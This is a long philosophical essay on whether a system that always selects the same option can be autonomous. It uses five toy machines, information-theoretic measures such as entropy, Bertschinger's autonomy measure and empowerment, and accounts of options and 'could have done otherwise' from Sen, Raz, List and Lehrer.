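# Autonomy in systems that always select the same option, and how an observer could detect it

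## The question and five example machines

Autonomy, in its most general sense, means governing one's own conduct. Moral and political philosophers apply the term to persons, and engineers have borrowed it for robots, vehicles and software that work without an operator. In both fields, the typical example is something that acts differently at different times, depending on its own assessment of the situation. Some systems, however, have done the same thing every time anyone has observed them. It is not obvious whether such a system can be autonomous, or how an observer could find out.

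Two sealed boxes each have a slot for inputs and a window that displays a letter, and each has displayed x a thousand times in a row. One box contains a mechanism that compares x with another letter, y, each time and has always selected x. The other contains a stamp with an x on it and nothing that could produce a y. Their records are identical, but it is natural to say that the first box has picked x a thousand times and the second has merely emitted it. Does this difference affect whether either box governs its own conduct? If so, how could an outside observer tell which box is which?

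An *option* is something a system could do in its situation, whether or not it ever does it, and the *option set* is all the options the system has on a given occasion. The box that compares has the option set {x, y}, and the box with the stamp has {x}. A *constant system* is one whose output has been the same on every observed occasion. Constancy describes only the record of outputs, not the mechanism that produced them, so a constant system may stop being constant when someone tries a new input.

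A *black-box observer* sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and may or may not be able to change the inputs. A *white-box observer* can also inspect and alter the system's internal parts. An *intervention* sets an input, an option or an internal part to a chosen value to see what changes. Psychologists who test human participants are usually black-box observers who can control the inputs. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) builds this position into its mathematics. The experimenter sees the task and the participant's actions, but has to infer the beliefs, valuations and decisions behind those actions.

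### Five machines

Two boxes are too few to separate the features that matter, so the examples here are five small machines. Each takes a whole number from 0 to 4 as input and outputs either x or y.

The *Fixed machine* outputs x for every input and has no part that could produce y. The *Table machine* looks up its output in a stored list, which gives x for inputs 0, 1 and 2, and y for inputs 3 and 4. Neither machine makes any comparisons.

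The *Flexible chooser* scores x at 5 and y at 3 plus the input, which is a whole number from 0 to 4. It outputs the available option with the higher score, or x if they tie. With both options available, it outputs y on inputs 3 and 4, and x on the others, including input 2, where the scores tie. The *Firm chooser* is the same except that it scores x at 10. Since y never scores above 7, this machine always outputs x when x is available. The *Blocked chooser* scores like the Flexible chooser, but a backup part turns any y into x before it leaves the machine. So on inputs 3 and 4, y scores higher but the machine still outputs x.

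| Machine | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | x | x | x | x | x |
| Table machine | x | x | x | y | y |
| Flexible chooser | x | x | x | y | y |
| Firm chooser | x | x | x | x | x |
| Blocked chooser | x | x | x | x | x |

All five machines emit x on inputs 0 and 1, and they also agree on input 2, so an observer who sees only these inputs cannot tell the machines apart, however often the inputs are repeated. Inputs 3 and 4 separate the machines into only two groups. The Table machine matches the Flexible chooser on every input. The Fixed machine, the Firm chooser and the Blocked chooser also match one another on every input, although the Fixed machine does no arithmetic, the Firm chooser does the arithmetic and always gets the same winner, and the Blocked chooser has its winner overruled on two of the five inputs.

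The Firm chooser is not a contrived example. Ostwald and colleagues point out that a deterministic agent built to maximise value will select the same option on every trial if that option always has the highest value.

The word "could" in the definition of an option can be read in two ways. All five machines are deterministic, so the same machine given the same input always emits the same letter. If "could emit y" means that y might come out with the machine and its input exactly as they are, then no machine here ever has more than one option, and the contrast between the two sealed boxes disappears. Most people who think the contrast is real use "could" more loosely. They mean that the Firm chooser has a working route to emitting y and would use it if y scored higher or if someone removed x from the menu, whereas the Fixed machine has no such route. The Blocked chooser is awkward on either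 reading, because it scores two candidates but can only ever emit one letter.

The machines are simple so that we can change one feature and keep the others fixed. The examples don't assume that a device which compares 10 with 7 governs itself in any rich sense. For the Firm chooser, the useful question is whether always emitting x would still count against its autonomy if it met every other requirement for autonomy.

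### Two questions that run together

People sometimes say that a machine that always does the same thing isn't really choosing. They may be making a claim about concepts, that unvarying behaviour is incompatible with choice or autonomy, whatever goes on inside the machine. Or they may be making a claim about evidence, that an observer has no reason to think such a machine chooses. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

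For example, two people with the complete blueprint of the Firm chooser know the scores, know that x will always win, and know that the machine would output y if x were unavailable. They can still disagree about whether a system with this structure could be autonomous, and no further measurement will help, because they disagree about what autonomy requires. If they then agree that autonomy requires at least two options, but have only a sealed machine and no blueprint, they can't tell whether the machine meets that requirement, because a Fixed machine would have produced the same record.

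The conceptual question does bear on the evidential one, because an account of autonomy fixes what an observer has to look for. If autonomy requires variation in behaviour, outputs are the right place to look, and a record that covers enough different inputs goes most of the way. If autonomy requires options that may go forever unused, a list of outputs leaves out the very thing at issue. And if autonomy depends on how the output comes about, the observer needs either access to the inside or an argument that behaviour can stand in for it. (The long dispute over whether intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence has much the same shape.)

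### "Autonomous" in engineering and in philosophy

Some apparent disagreement about constant systems arises only because people use the word "autonomy" in two ways. Engineers mainly use it to mean working without a human operator. The standard vocabulary for robotics, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and ISO keeps that wording in its draft of the next edition. This definition does not require a system to have options, so a welding robot that makes the same weld all day would qualify, provided that it relies on its sensors. The Fixed machine would not qualify because it ignores its input, not because it always selects the same option.

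Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, review a wide range of engineering definitions and report a common contrast between automation and autonomy. An automated machine follows a fixed pattern whether or not the pattern achieves the desired effect, as when a toaster runs for the same time with every kind of bread. An autonomous machine, in this sense, can take account of changes in its surroundings, as a toaster would if it sensed how brown the bread was. Its behaviour can still be constant, since the sensing toaster may well run for the same time every morning if it is given the same bread.

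Goodrich and colleagues define a robot's *behavior potential* as the set of courses of events that its algorithm can bring about within a time limit, from any starting state. Its *success potential* is the subset of those courses that pass through a goal state. They call the size of the second set divided by the size of the first *fulfillment*, and use it to measure how far the robot can manage without help. A thermostat whose goal is to keep a room at or below a set temperature can score a perfect 1, given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time. They conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in needing no human input, though its behavior potential is small. A Fixed machine whose only task is to emit x would also score 1 by this measure. A constant system can therefore have the highest possible fulfillment even though its behavior potential is minimal.

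Other engineers include choice in their definitions but differ on what it involves. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, formalises an autonomous decisive system as one that always chooses the action it currently believes to be best. Such a system simulates its alternatives before it acts, so Rakow assumes that it has several options, but the definition allows the same action to be best every time. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, requires a nondeterministic choice among several policies.

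In philosophy, autonomy keeps its literal sense of self-rule, and whether there is an operator is a side issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), to be autonomous is to govern oneself, which means being moved by considerations and desires that are in some way one's own and do not merely come from outside. The entry distinguishes autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move one to act, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints and perhaps with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Anyone who draws this distinction will tend to treat having options as a matter of freedom and see no need to mention options in a definition of autonomy.

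Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, divide accounts of autonomy differently, into psychological accounts, which concern a person's relation to her own motives, and personal accounts, which also concern her circumstances. Their psychological example is John Christman, who asks whether a person can form and act on values and whether she would feel alienated from those values if she reflected on them at length. Their personal example is Marina Oshana, who asks whether a person has actual power over how her life goes. Oshana makes options part of the definition and follows Joseph Raz in holding that an autonomous person needs a variety of relevant and attractive ones. Rubel and colleagues give the example of someone whose only choice is whether to eat bland food now or later, and who lacks autonomy over her diet despite having two options.

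So a definition is likely to mention options when the question is what a system or person is in a position to do. It can leave them out when the question is whether the system needs an operator or where the motives came from.

### What "selects" can mean

The verb in "always selects the same option" is also ambiguous. It could refer to either *action determination* or *decision taking*, which the computer scientist Jan Bergstra distinguishes in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012). Action determination is choosing an action from a menu and carrying it out, mostly in real time. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red determines whether to stop abruptly, stop gently or keep going. Decision taking is rarer. The decision taker acts in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve them. The act also produces a separate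 *decision outcome*, a tangible piece of information that others may then put into effect. For example, signing the contract for a second-hand car is taking a decision, and the contract is its outcome.

On this usage, software agents choose without deciding. Bergstra argues that intelligent artificial behaviour does not need a store of decision outcomes, and that it is hard to imagine an artificial agent in a role with authority unless it impersonates a human who holds such a role. He does not rule out decision taking by software but treats it as an advanced feature, and he admits that his position depends on a rather "exotic" definition. His earlier and longer *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2011) uses slightly different definitions, calling selection from a ready-made menu a *choice* and keeping "action determination" for cases without such a menu. Neither counts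 as a decision in either paper.

None of the five machines takes decisions in Bergstra's sense. The Flexible chooser and the Firm chooser select x by running a comparison over a menu, and "chooser" in their names means only that. The Table machine selects x only in the weak sense that it outputs x where another input would have made it output y. What the Blocked chooser selects depends on whether one looks at its internal decision or its action. Ostwald and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal, unobserved decision, a much less demanding notion than Bergstra's, from its observable action, which may not match the decision. On inputs 3 and 4, the Blocked chooser's decision in their sense is y and its action is x.

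Bergstra warns that observers of an emergency evacuation may speak of "the evacuation decision" as though somebody must have taken one, when perhaps nobody did. He compares this to speaking of the top of a stack that may turn out to be empty. Similarly, a thousand x's from a sealed box do not by themselves establish that it selected x a thousand times. Bergstra does hold that an agent who decides always has other options, though the only alternative anyone considered may have been to take no decision.

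The three main answers differ on whether autonomy also requires other options, and what it requires of them. The first is that autonomy requires behaviour that actually varies, which would exclude the Fixed machine, the Firm chooser and the Blocked chooser. The second is that other options must exist but the system need never take them, a condition that the Firm chooser meets and the Fixed machine does not. The third is that a system with a single option can still govern itself if its conduct comes about in the right way. Defenders of this view draw on Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which people act for their own reasons while a hidden backup would prevent them from doing anything else.

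## The view that autonomy requires varied behaviour

The case against calling a constant system autonomous starts from the premise that a self-governing system is not governed by somebody else. The builder of the Fixed machine decided its behaviour before anyone switched it on. One could argue that the builder of the Firm chooser did the same thing less directly, by scoring x so high that no other option could win while x is available. On this view, the Firm chooser is a Fixed machine with added calculations that don't affect what it selects, and every selection of x results from the builder's original scoring.

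Output that varies with input doesn't show that a system compares anything. The Flexible chooser's output varies in this way, but so does the Table machine's, and the Table machine compares nothing. This variation doesn't remove the worry about outside government either, because whoever sets the Flexible chooser's input can get an x or a y from it on demand. Someone who takes that worry seriously will therefore want a system whose output can differ even when its input is the same. None of the five machines can do this, since they are deterministic.

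### Sanchis's model

Sanchis includes this stronger demand in his definition of autonomy, which applies to one attribute of an agent at a time. An *attribute* is a simple property that an agent clearly has or lacks, such as mobility or replication, and a *policy* is a particular way of using it. A program that moves between computers might follow a set route, return to its starting point, or head for the computer with the most free disk space. It is autonomous in its mobility if it can choose nondeterministically among several such policies and can change its policy while running.

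The agent chooses a policy in two steps. First, a deterministic component selects one policy from a list of at least two, always making the same selection for the same inputs. Then a random component keeps that selection, replaces it with another policy, or cancels it by selecting an "empty policy", in which case the agent does nothing with that attribute.

According to Sanchis, the deterministic component makes the agent's behaviour coherent, and an agent with only the random component would be too chaotic to count as autonomous. Without the random component, the agent would be "a simple program". He argues that the random component separates the agent's autonomy from the monitoring of the agent, and protects it from "all recurring forms of explicit or implicit command". He presumably means that an operator who knew the selector's rule could otherwise steer the agent by arranging its inputs.

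Sanchis also built an agent of this kind. It travels around a network of Linux computers, collects the names of the users logged in on each one, and emails the results to its own user before it stops. It has two policies for moving: it can choose its next destination at random, or it can follow a circular route back to its starting point. The deterministic component keeps the current policy until it finishes, then selects a new one. The random component leaves this selection unchanged, forces the random-destination policy, or selects the empty policy, which in this program ends the agent's run. Sanchis distinguishes choosing a destination at random from choosing a policy at random. An agent that could only do the first would visit computers in an unpredictable order, but by his definition it would not be autonomous with regard to mobility, because it would have only one policy.

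The travelling agent also perceives which computer it is on and whether a leftover copy of itself is there, which would indicate a fault. It has only one policy for each kind of perception and nothing that chooses between policies, so Sanchis denies that it is autonomous in either respect. Unlike Goodrich and colleagues, he also denies that thermostats are autonomous.

We can apply Sanchis's model to the five machines if we treat emitting a letter as the attribute and x and y as the policies. The Fixed machine fails because it has only one policy. The Firm chooser has two candidate policies but no random component, so it is a simple program. The model excludes the Flexible chooser for the same reason, even though its output varies, so constant output is not what excludes the Firm chooser.

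The model also doesn't rule out every constant system. If we add a random component to the Firm chooser that changes the selected letter one time in a thousand on average, the new machine meets Sanchis's condition, yet it has about a 37% chance of emitting x a thousand times in a row. He requires that the output could vary on the same input, and a record of outputs may not reveal whether it could.

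### Unpredictability

Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, extends the design from autonomy to free will. He defines an agent as having free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another choice at random. His example is an agent that has to reach a place up to ten kilometres away. It normally drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day the predictable choice is walking, but a switch may make the agent choose again, this time at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. The switch is triggered by *influences*, which are conditions that the agent may not know about, such as a change of mood.

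He defends the order of the parts by considering what would happen without it. If the random part came first, obscure influences would determine whether the agent ever reached a rational choice. If there were no switch, the random part would always determine the final outcome.

Sanchis also compares his model with older models, which he traces to William James. These describe free will as a process that generates possibilities and then selects one. He considers them too broad, because a chess program does this whenever it moves and so would have free will. His own model excludes the chess program because the program makes no second, random choice after selecting its best move.

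Krausová and Hazan (2013), in *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a machine would need artificially constructed free will to fully emulate human mental functioning, and their keywords include "real random generator". In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List reads both them and Sanchis as relating free will to unpredictability. He also cites *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025), by the physicist Mark Hadley, as a discussion of whether free will requires unpredictability.

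Hadley's earlier paper, *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, makes unpredictability look like a poor requirement for autonomy, because it is so easy to build into a machine. The paper describes a clockwork fairground figure that takes a coin, pours a cup of tea, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. The simplest version drinks every time. A wheel can make it drink every other time, and a second wheel that reverses the lever at every seventh coin is enough to baffle most onlookers. With ten cogs that each have ten gear ratios, the mechanism has ten billion internal states. All of these figures are deterministic, and an engineer who knows the design and the wheels' current positions can predict every drink.

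So whether the figure is unpredictable depends on who is watching. If autonomy required unpredictability, the figure would be autonomous for the crowd but not for the engineer, and it would stop being autonomous for anyone who read the drawings. A defender could require real chance instead, which no drawings would remove. But Hadley points out that someone could record a quantum random number generator's results and cut them into a gear wheel. The wheel's output would be fixed in advance, and nobody outside a sealed box could tell it from the generator's.

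Hadley's own model of free will produces variation without chance. His agent is deterministic but values independence, and it satisfies this desire by responding to "challenges". Telling such an agent that it always picks x would presumably give it a reason to pick y. By generating challenges internally, the agent builds up a record of having done otherwise. Because this variation comes from something the agent values, it has a better claim to be self-government than a random draw does. But that claim depends on the agent's desire for independence, and an agent with other values might have no reason to vary.

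### Measuring variation in observed behaviour

Instead of looking for hidden randomness, one could try to measure autonomy from behaviour itself. The usual tools come from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable is an observer's uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

The sum runs over all the values s that the variable can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A constant system's recorded outputs therefore have an entropy of 0 too. The *mutual information* between two variables is the amount by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

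I(input; output) = H(output) − H(output | input)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the output when the observer knows the input.

Suppose that an observer gives the Flexible chooser only the inputs 0 and 1. It always emits x, so there is no uncertainty about the output for the input to reduce, and the two share 0 bits. If the observer instead uses all the inputs from 0 to 4 equally often, the machine emits x on three of the five and y on the other two:

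H(output) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits

Since the input determines the letter, H(output | input) is 0, and the input and output share the full 0.971 bits. If the observer used only inputs 2 and 3, equally often, the input and output would share exactly 1 bit, even though the machine is the same. If these numbers measured the machine's autonomy, an observer could make it more autonomous by sending it different inputs.

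Measures of the information shared between a machine's input and output would also measure the wrong thing. They would give a high score to a machine controlled by its input, and a score of zero to one that ignores its input and flips a coin, however varied its output.

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, avoid this problem by crediting the environment first. They propose, tentatively, that a system is autonomous to the extent that its present state helps to predict its next state once the observer already knows the history of the environment. If Sₙ is the system's state at step n, Sₙ₊₁ is its next state, and the E's are the states of the environment over the last few steps, the measure is

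A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₖ)

This is a conditional mutual information. It equals the uncertainty about the next state given the environment's history, minus the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the present state.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the measure to look for the boundaries of biological individuals, and they show how it fits into a larger sum. In the simplest case, with only the latest state of the environment, everything that the system and its environment jointly reveal about the next state divides into two parts:

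I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

The first part is the environment's contribution, and the second is the system's autonomy. For the Flexible chooser, the state is the letter it has just emitted, and Eₙ is the input that produces the next letter. With inputs 0 to 4 drawn independently and equally often, the total is 0.971 bits. All of it is the environment's contribution, because once the observer knows the input, no uncertainty about the next letter remains for the previous letter to reduce.

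| Machine | Bits shared by input and output, inputs 0 and 1 | Bits shared by input and output, inputs 0 to 4 | Autonomy measure A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table machine | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Flexible chooser | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Firm chooser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked chooser | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five machines score zero because none has memory. Each letter depends only on the current input. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a research report on the same measure, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, which fits this result. When the state is the visible letter, a constant record does guarantee a score of zero, because A can never exceed the entropy of the next state. But the Flexible chooser also scores zero, and its record isn't constant. So the Firm chooser's score gives no reason to think that it needs varied behaviour to be autonomous.

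A system with memory can score highly without choosing anything. The version of Hadley's fairground figure that drinks at every second coin scores 1 bit. The coins are all alike, so they don't help an observer predict whether it will drink, but its last action lets the observer predict this with certainty. The version that drinks at every coin scores 0. The first version has one extra wheel, which seems unlikely to give it any autonomy.

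The measure also conflicts with Sanchis's condition. Our Firm chooser with a random component meets his condition but still scores 0, because it makes a fresh draw each time and stores nothing. His travelling agent could score higher, because it carries its current policy from one step to the next. Both approaches appeal to variation, but Sanchis looks for output that the past does not fix, while Bertschinger and colleagues look for output that the system's own past helps to predict.

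Bertschinger and colleagues say that their formula works well provided that the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not combine *synergetically*. Suppose a machine emits y next if its present letter is x and its input is 1, or if its present letter is y and its input is 0, and otherwise emits x. If both inputs are equally likely at every step, neither the present letter nor the input alone gives any information about the next letter. The formula still assigns the system one full bit of autonomy, even though the present letter and the input jointly determine the next letter.

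If the system has full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the simpler quantity I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), because that history is then largely the system's own doing and deducting it would make no sense. This version can easily give misleading results when the system lacks that control. If an observer feeds the Flexible chooser 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on, the letters alternate and the simpler quantity is 1 bit, even though the machine has no memory and the pattern comes entirely from the observer. When influence runs in both directions, observed correlations don't settle which side produced them. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of the measure for cases where the observer knows how the system and environment interact.

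*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) takes a similar approach with a different statistical tool, *Granger causality*, which tests whether the past of one variable improves predictions of another. Seth defines a variable's *G-autonomy* as how much its own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from the past of its environment alone. In a simulation of predation, he found that evolutionary adaptation increased the agents' G-autonomy.

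Seth's method predicts each value from a weighted sum of past values, so using it here requires coding x as 0 and y as 1. It assigns no autonomy to a constant system, because predictions of the system's output already have no error for its past to remove. It also assigns none to the Flexible chooser if the inputs are independent of one another. If the inputs come in long runs, however, the chooser may appear to have some autonomy even though it has no memory. This is because its output jumps from x to y between inputs 2 and 3, which a weighted sum of inputs can't reproduce exactly, and the previous output can help to correct the error. The results of both methods therefore depend on what the environment did during the observation.

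### Randomness and control

The deeper difficulty for Sanchis's version of the view is that random behaviour doesn't look like self-government. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) presents this as a dilemma: an agent chooses from a set of possibilities by a procedure that is either deterministic, which leaves no genuine choice, or non-deterministic, which leaves only randomness and so no control. The paper's solution is to treat free will as the power to choose against certain odds or compulsions, not as unpredictability.

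Sanchis can't solve the problem by combining the two procedures, so that one supplies the control and the other the freedom, because they take turns. The agent does what the simple program would have done unless the random component intervenes, and then it does something that its selector didn't favour. For example, the Firm chooser scores x at 10 and y at 3 on input 0. If the random component makes it emit y, its own evaluation gives no reason to prefer that letter to x. Sanchis's example of the sunny day seems more appealing because he attributes the switch to an intuition or a change of mood. But a mood belongs to the agent, and if the agent cycles because it is in the mood to cycle, the random draw doesn't explain the choice.

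The physicist Seth Lloyd similarly argues in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that quantum chance adds randomness to decision making but no freedom. He also argues that even a deterministic process can have outcomes that the decider cannot predict. Someone who values unpredictability can therefore have it without randomness. This kind of unpredictability doesn't require varied behaviour either, because a person who can't foresee the result of her own deliberation may still reach the same result every time.

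Sanchis's remaining argument is that randomness protects an agent from command. If resistance to command were the test, the constant machines would pass, because nobody can make the Fixed machine or the Firm chooser emit y by choosing its input, whereas anyone can do this to the Flexible chooser. The builders of the constant machines did command them permanently, but the builder of a Sanchis agent also installed its random component and set its probabilities. If a builder's influence is enough to destroy autonomy, randomness doesn't restore it.

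### The diner who never orders alcohol

List uses his own behaviour in restaurants to test the demand that choices be unpredictable. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders a non-alcoholic one. His friends know this and can predict what he will order. He says that he still makes a genuine choice on each visit, and that he is predictable because he chooses for reasons other people can understand. List is writing about free will, which he associates with autonomous agency. He requires that the diner could have ordered otherwise, in a sense compatible with determinism, but rejects the further demand that the choice be unpredictable.

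Suppose the diner acquired a random component that made him order wine, which he still dislikes, on one evening in ten. His orders would vary and his friends would find him harder to predict, but he would have less control over what he drinks.

Defenders of the variation view can reply that the diner isn't a constant system. He orders different food, goes to different restaurants and does many other things between meals, and we may be relying on all this when we judge that his drink order is a choice. The Firm chooser does nothing outside its one task. This is a fair point about why we are so sure of the diner, but Sanchis can't use it, because Sanchis assesses autonomy one attribute at a time and would have to assess the drink order by itself. The reply also gives up the claim that a choice has to vary to be the chooser's own, and requires only that something in the chooser's conduct varies.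 Its defenders still have to explain how variation in what the diner eats could make his choice of drink his own.

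## The view that other options must exist but need not be taken

List's diner never orders alcohol, but wine is on the menu and the waiter would bring it if he asked. Perhaps the availability of wine makes his soft drink a choice, regardless of how varied the rest of his life is. On this second account of autonomy, a system governs its own conduct only if it has at least one other option, which it need never take. A record of always selecting the same option is then not evidence for or against the system's autonomy.

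The economist Amartya Sen gives the best-known example of how an option can matter even if nobody takes it in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). Two people eat nothing for a week. One is fasting, and the other is starving because she has no food. Records of their meals would be identical, but Sen holds that they are doing different things, because fasting means going without food when one could eat. He calls what a person manages to do or be her *functionings*, and the combinations of functionings open to her make up her *capability set*. The two people have the same functioning, going without food, but different capability sets.

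The person who fasts and the person who starves probably also differ in what they want, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast comes from whether they have food. We can separate the two factors by considering someone who has resolved to fast but doesn't know that her larder is empty. She isn't fasting by Sen's definition, though not everyone will agree.

Unused options can also help explain behaviour. In another of Sen's examples, from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket because taking it would be rude. She would have taken one if there had been two, so the second apple changes what she does although she never eats it. List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) makes a similar point about decision theory in general, where adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts even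 if the agent doesn't choose that option. List argues that these effects are hard to understand unless the agent could have chosen the option in at least a thin sense.

Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, reports a related argument by List. An agent with only one option always picks both the best and the worst option it has. The Fixed machine's only option is x, which ranks both highest and lowest whatever score we give it, so describing the machine as maximising its score explains nothing. The same description of the Firm chooser is informative, because y is also an option and a machine that minimised its score would have emitted y.

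Joseph Raz, whom Oshana follows, holds that having other options is not enough for autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can hardly move, and his only decisions are whether to eat or sleep now or a little later, and whether to scratch his ear. Raz also imagines a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive and has no time to think about anything else. Raz denies that either of them leads an autonomous life, because the man's options are all trivial and, although the woman's decisions matter enormously, nearly everything she could do at each moment would probably get her killed.

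Raz concludes that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as well as suitable mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation. An adequate range includes long-term projects as well as small daily matters, but nobody has to take any particular option. A monk may spend forty years in a monastery whose gate is never locked, and Raz's requirement gives us no reason to call him less autonomous for never leaving.

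The hounded woman is a problem for the view that a second option is always enough. She could stop running, so she has another option in the plain sense, but like the Firm chooser she never takes it. Unlike hers, the Firm chooser's other option, y, is not a disaster and only scores lower than x, but two letters would still be a poor range by any standard. Raz was writing about whole lives, and we can't use his requirement to work out how many letters a machine needs.

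### Measuring the options a system has

Economists have tried to say exactly when one option set offers more freedom of choice than another. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
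- If an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Any transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms must rank sets by the number of options in them, even though each axiom looks modest. The proof is short for two sets with two options each, {a, b} and {c, d}. The first axiom implies that {a} and {c} offer the same freedom. Adding b to both gives {a, b} and {c, b}, which the third axiom makes equal. The first axiom also makes {b} and {d} equal, and adding c to both makes {c, b} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} and {c, d} offer the same freedom, whatever the four options are. The second axiom puts both sets above every set with one option, and similar steps deal with larger sets.

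By this measure the Firm chooser has more freedom of choice than the Fixed machine, two options against one, however badly y scores. Some people will see this disregard for quality as the purpose of the measure, and others as a flaw. Sen objected that counting ranks three dreadful options level with three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu were uneasy about the third axiom because it ignores similarity. Offering a red car adds much more to the choices of someone who could only travel by train than to those of someone who already has a blue car, but the axiom treats the two additions alike. The man in the pit would also do well on a count, since he can choose at any moment whether to scratch his ear.

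Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, approach the matter from the side of artificial agents. They wanted a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that doesn't depend on any particular goal. An agent's *empowerment* is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry to its own later inputs:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is a later input, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might perform its actions, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent usually takes. The measure therefore suits the view that options need never be taken.

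To apply this to the five machines, we have to assume that each machine can read its own window and tell an x from a y. If a machine can emit both letters, its next reading carries the most information about the action, 1 bit, when the two letters are equally likely. The Flexible chooser and the Table machine therefore have an empowerment of 1 bit. The Firm chooser does too, even though its actual output while x is available would give 0 bits, because it has a working route to y and the formula measures how much information that route could carry.

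The Fixed machine has an empowerment of 0 bits because it can emit only one letter. The Blocked chooser also has an empowerment of 0 bits, whether we define its action as the letter that wins the comparison or the letter that leaves the machine. Under the first definition, either winner puts an x in the window, so an observer can't tell from the window which letter won. Under the second, only one action is possible. If the backup leaked and let half of the y's through at random, empowerment under the first definition would rise to about 0.32 bits, which the machine would reach by having y win 40% of the time.

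When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart. It is therefore a count of options in which two options count as one if they make no difference to what the agent later senses. For a colour-blind traveller, the two cars would count as one option. This means that empowerment depends on the agent's senses as well as its options. If we cover the Flexible chooser's window so that it can't read its own output, its empowerment falls to 0 while its menu stays the same. The Table machine also gets the maximum score although it compares nothing, so we can use empowerment at most to tell whether a system has options, not whether it chooses among them.

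The calculation requires knowing what would follow from each action, including those the system has never performed, and an outside observer may not know this. Someone who has watched the Firm chooser emit a thousand x's knows what follows from x but nothing about y, so they can't say whether the answer is 1 bit or 0.

### What "could have" means for a deterministic machine

Both measures start from a list of things the system could do. The five machines are deterministic, however, and many philosophers have argued that a deterministic system can never do anything except what it does. Knowles states an informal version of this argument, which is known as the *consequence argument*. If determinism is true, then the past and the laws of nature together fix what an agent will do. No agent can change the past or break the laws, so no agent can do otherwise. Some philosophers reply by denying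 that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant way, but *No easy compatibilism* notes that many others find that reply too hard to accept. It seems better to look for a sense of "could" that is compatible with determinism.

The traditional account of what it means to have another option is the *conditional analysis*, which G. E. Moore proposed in *Ethics* (1912). On this analysis, "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had so chosen." That can be true even if the past determined her actual choice, so the analysis is compatible with determinism. It also seems to classify the machines correctly. The Firm chooser passes because it would have output y if y had won its comparison. The Blocked chooser fails because it outputs x on inputs 3 and 4 even though y wins.

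Keith Lehrer objects in *Cans without Ifs* (1968) that a person may be unable to make the choice itself. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and can't bring himself to choose one. It may still be true that if he chose one he would take it, since there is nothing wrong with his hand. The conditional is then true even though he can't take a sweet. Knowles gives a similar case of someone under hypnosis who can't want to go for a walk but would go if she wanted to.

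List adapts a more formal argument from Lehrer's earlier work. Consider two statements:

1. The agent does not try to do X.
2. If the agent does not try to do X, she cannot do X.

Together these premises entail that she cannot do X, but not that she would fail if she tried. So "she can do X" and "she would succeed if she tried" can't mean the same thing. A machine that compares x and y could illustrate this if its output of y were blocked by a lock that opens only when y wins the comparison. Whenever x wins, the lock is shut and the machine can't output y, although it would have output y if y had won.

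Lehrer's example of the sweets raises a particular problem for the Firm chooser, which gives x a fixed score of 10 and whose y can't win on any input while x is available. The conditional analysis can't help us decide whether that fixed score is more like a phobia or more like the diner's dislike of alcohol, because it gives the same answer in both cases.

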